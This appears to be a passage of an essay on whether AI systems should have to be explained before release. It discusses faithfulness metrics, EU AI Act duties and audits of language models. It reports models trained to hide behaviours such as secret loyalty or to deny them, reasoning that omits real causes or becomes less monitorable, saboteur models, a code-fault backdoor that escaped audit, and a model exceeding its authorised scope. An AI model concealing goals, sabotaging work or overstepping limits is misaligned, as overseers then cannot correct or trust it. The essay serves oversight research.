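An evaluator can measure faithfulness as the bank did, by the share of decisions and changes that an explanation predicts correctly. Completeness is the share of the system's behaviour that the explanation covers. Improving one can reduce the other. Suppose a narrow rule covers 40% of applications and predicts 99% of those decisions, while the bank's rule covers every application and predicts 93%. The narrow rule gives the applicants it covers a more reliable explanation, but a regulator learns nothing from it about the other 60% of applications.

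An evaluator can also measure whether people predict the system's decisions better after reading the explanation. Suppose loan officers correctly predict 72% of the model's decisions without any explanation, 73% after reading an irrelevant text of the same length, and 84% after reading the explanation. The explanation accounts for about 11 percentage points of the improvement. The irrelevant text is a control, needed because people may try harder when given something to read.

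Asking officers whether they are satisfied with an explanation does not measure how well they understand the model. If another explanation raises their satisfaction but leaves the accuracy of their predictions at 72%, it has increased their trust without improving their understanding. They may then correct the model less often, which would make it less safe to use.

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, asked which measures would help people comply with the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. They derived four criteria for a measure of explainability:

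- Risk-focused: it shows how well an explanation lets people assess risks to the rights and freedoms of those affected, such as refused borrowers.
- Model-agnostic: it works for every type of AI system the law covers, from simple rules to neural networks.
- Goal-aware: it adapts to what different people need, so it can assess an explanation for a loan officer as well as one for a regulator.
- Intelligible and accessible: people can find out how the measure works and can reproduce its results.

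The criteria conflict with each other. Measures that rely on human participants can work for any system and any purpose, but they are expensive and hard to reproduce. Causal measures can be easier to reproduce, but Sovrano and colleagues found none that worked for every type of model, and these measures cover only goals related to causality. Sovrano and colleagues conclude that different measures may have to serve different roles.

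They also classified existing measures by three properties adapted from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: how much relevant detail the information covers, how clear it is, and how useful it is for producing explanations. Only two measures covered all three. The comparison was qualitative, and the designers of each measure had tested it only on narrow applications.

The four criteria do not include truth, which Sovrano and colleagues treat as a separate property because a high-quality explanation can still be wrong, as has often happened in science, and correct information can explain very little. A measure that meets all four criteria could give a high score to a clear, relevant but false account of the loan model, so a release requirement needs a separate test of faithfulness.

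### What the EU AI Act requires

Sovrano and colleagues found two purposes for explanations in the draft Act. One was to help a system's users interpret its output and overrule it when necessary, and the other was to show that the system complies with the law. The adopted Act keeps both purposes. It calls organisations that use a system "deployers" and those that supply it "providers".

According to the Act's recitals on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers intended systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, such as loan models, to count as high-risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the provider of such a system must write technical documentation to demonstrate compliance.

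The European Commission's *Article 13* also requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

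Applicants have a right to an explanation under another part of the Act, but only after a decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

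Neither article sets a test of faithfulness or a minimum score, or requires evidence from the model's internals. The bank in the example could tell a refused applicant about the debt rule, in good faith, without knowing that her postcode had decided the case. The Act requires providers to supply information before release, but these articles do not make release depend on showing why the model behaves as it does. A provider of an opaque model could probably comply as long as deployers had enough information to interpret its output and use it properly.

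The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The amendments came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the new dates in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The December 2027 date applies to the loan model.

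The timing of Article 86, the right to an explanation, is less clear. It is in a different chapter from the main duties, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, the Act's original general date. But the right covers only certain high-risk systems, and the main rules for those systems do not start until December 2027, so applicants may find it hard to use the right before then.

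### Asking the model

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty. The models at first disclosed the behaviour in answer to about 9% or 51% of questions, depending on how the researchers had instilled it. Further training against disclosure reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. A developer should therefore give little weight to a model's denial, especially if training may have rewarded the model for hiding a fault.

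Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An evaluator can test whether this reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a misleading hint changes a model's answer to 80 questions, but the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 20 of those cases. In the other 60 cases, or 75%, the reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer, even if it sounds sensible.

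Another method is to alter the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which Anthropic helped to produce, added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it, then measured how the answers changed. If a serious mistake in the reasoning never changes the answer, the answer probably does not depend on the reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that models do not always describe their reasoning accurately, and questioned whether reading it would be enough to catch safety problems reliably. Another Anthropic study from 2025 found that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased reasoning did not make it perform worse, which is some evidence that the exact wording did not carry hidden information. But even reasoning with no hidden information can leave out the real cause of an answer.

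These studies used older models, and newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become less monitorable, meaning it was less useful for detecting misbehaviour. A release requirement that relied on written reasoning alone would therefore weaken as models changed, even if its wording stayed the same.

### What audits have found

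Auditors can check what a model says about itself against other evidence. In July 2025, Anthropic described an AI agent that investigates other models by talking to them, searching their training data and examining their internals. The company tested the agent on a model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the agent found the root cause in 10 to 13% of runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

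Pooling helps because single runs often got stuck on an early hypothesis. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten runs would find the goal 75% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise which run was right.

With a 42% success rate, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and the audit finds 42% of those goals and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden goal falls only from 10% to about 6%. An audit that found 90% of such goals would reduce it to about 1%.

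Even the 42% may be too optimistic. Anthropic developed the agent on the same hidden-goal exercise it used for the test, and faults that researchers create on purpose may not resemble those that arise by accident.

The standard agent in AuditBench could suggest up to ten hidden behaviours per model, and one of them was correct about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. They used another model to generate many varied prompts for the model under investigation, and needed no access to its internals.

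Tools that examine a model's internals had mixed results and helped mainly with easier cases, although some gains were large. In one group of models with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, the success rate rose from 0% to 88% with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about internal activity. In Anthropic's earlier exercise, tools for examining internals and searching training data were essential. Auditors can't yet predict which tool will expose a given fault.

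Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Agents used helpful tools too rarely, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and mistook it for a quirk. Someone still has to turn a list of suspicious internal features into a claim about what the model does and why, and then test the claim.

Detecting that a model is dangerous is easier than finding the cause. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

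The auditor classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

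In one transcript, a saboteur model explained its behaviour clearly, writing in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the models to hide their aims from auditors, and they warn that subtler sabotage or an ability to recognise tests would make auditing harder.

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that, in a later exercise, an audit failed to detect a model that researchers had trained to introduce faults into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Auditors had succeeded in the three previous exercises. The company's monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, so the case supports keeping other safeguards even after a successful audit.

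### Objections to the requirement

Developers may produce plausible but false explanations, and people tend to accept an explanation that sounds sensible, as the bank's debt rule did. Testing by intervention is a good safeguard, because a false explanation usually leads to wrong predictions when someone changes the factors it mentions or leaves out. It works less well if developers train a model on the same tests, since the model may learn to produce explanations that pass. Evaluators would therefore have to keep some interventions secret and change them between releases.

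The objection that testing takes too much work is weaker for simple systems. The bank's three tests required 1,600 decisions from a model that can make them in minutes. For language models, the January audit shows that a little expert time can be useful, but two hours were enough only because the saboteurs were overt. Anthropic spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check the AI graders and monitors it used for Mythos Preview. A regulator could demand more evidence for systems that can do more harm, requiring far less for a film recommender than for a model with access to a company's servers.

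The lack of an agreed threshold is a more serious problem. For the loan model, a limit of 1% on changes caused by postcodes is clear, and people can argue about whether it is too high. Evidence from a language model's internals has no comparable unit. If researchers could explain 60% of a model's internal features, the remaining 40% might be harmless grammar or include a hidden goal.

Anthropic suggests it would be informative to measure the share of possible inputs that trigger computations people would consider misaligned. This would require perfect interpretability, and even then, Anthropic notes, people might not always be able to decide which computations are misaligned. For now, regulators could set thresholds for particular claims about a model, such as how much a postcode affects its output, but not for how well someone understands the whole model.

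Some opaque systems perform better than explainable ones. Suppose an opaque system finds 95 of 100 tumours in medical scans and an explainable one finds 90. Requiring an explanation would mean missing five more tumours. Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work, because trials showed that they did. It would be hard to justify a stricter rule for an AI system that has passed equally good trials.

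The comparison with drugs supports releasing the scanner, but it is weaker for a capable language model, which, unlike a drug, might recognise a test and behave differently in it. A hospital can also keep checking the scanner against later diagnoses, whereas a model with broad access to computer systems might cause serious harm before anyone notices. The case for requiring an explanation is therefore strongest for systems whose tests may not resemble real use and whose mistakes are hard to reverse. Researchers also find these systems the hardest to explain.

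### Withholding a model without an explanation

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, shows that a developer can withhold a model without knowing why it misbehaves. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI based its decision on tests of the model's alignment, not on an explanation of its behaviour.

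One well-documented failure can be enough to show that a model is not ready, whatever caused it. Good test results are weaker evidence that a model is ready, since a system with a hidden fault may produce the same results. Requiring an explanation of a model's behaviour before deployment would therefore mainly affect models that pass their tests. It would not have changed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

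An explanation would matter more if a model passed a test only after retraining. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in 10% of test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. It may have learned to stay within its authority or to recognise the test situations. Before deciding on release, the developer could write down how the model would behave on a new kind of task under each explanation, then change the signs that might reveal a test and see which prediction is right.
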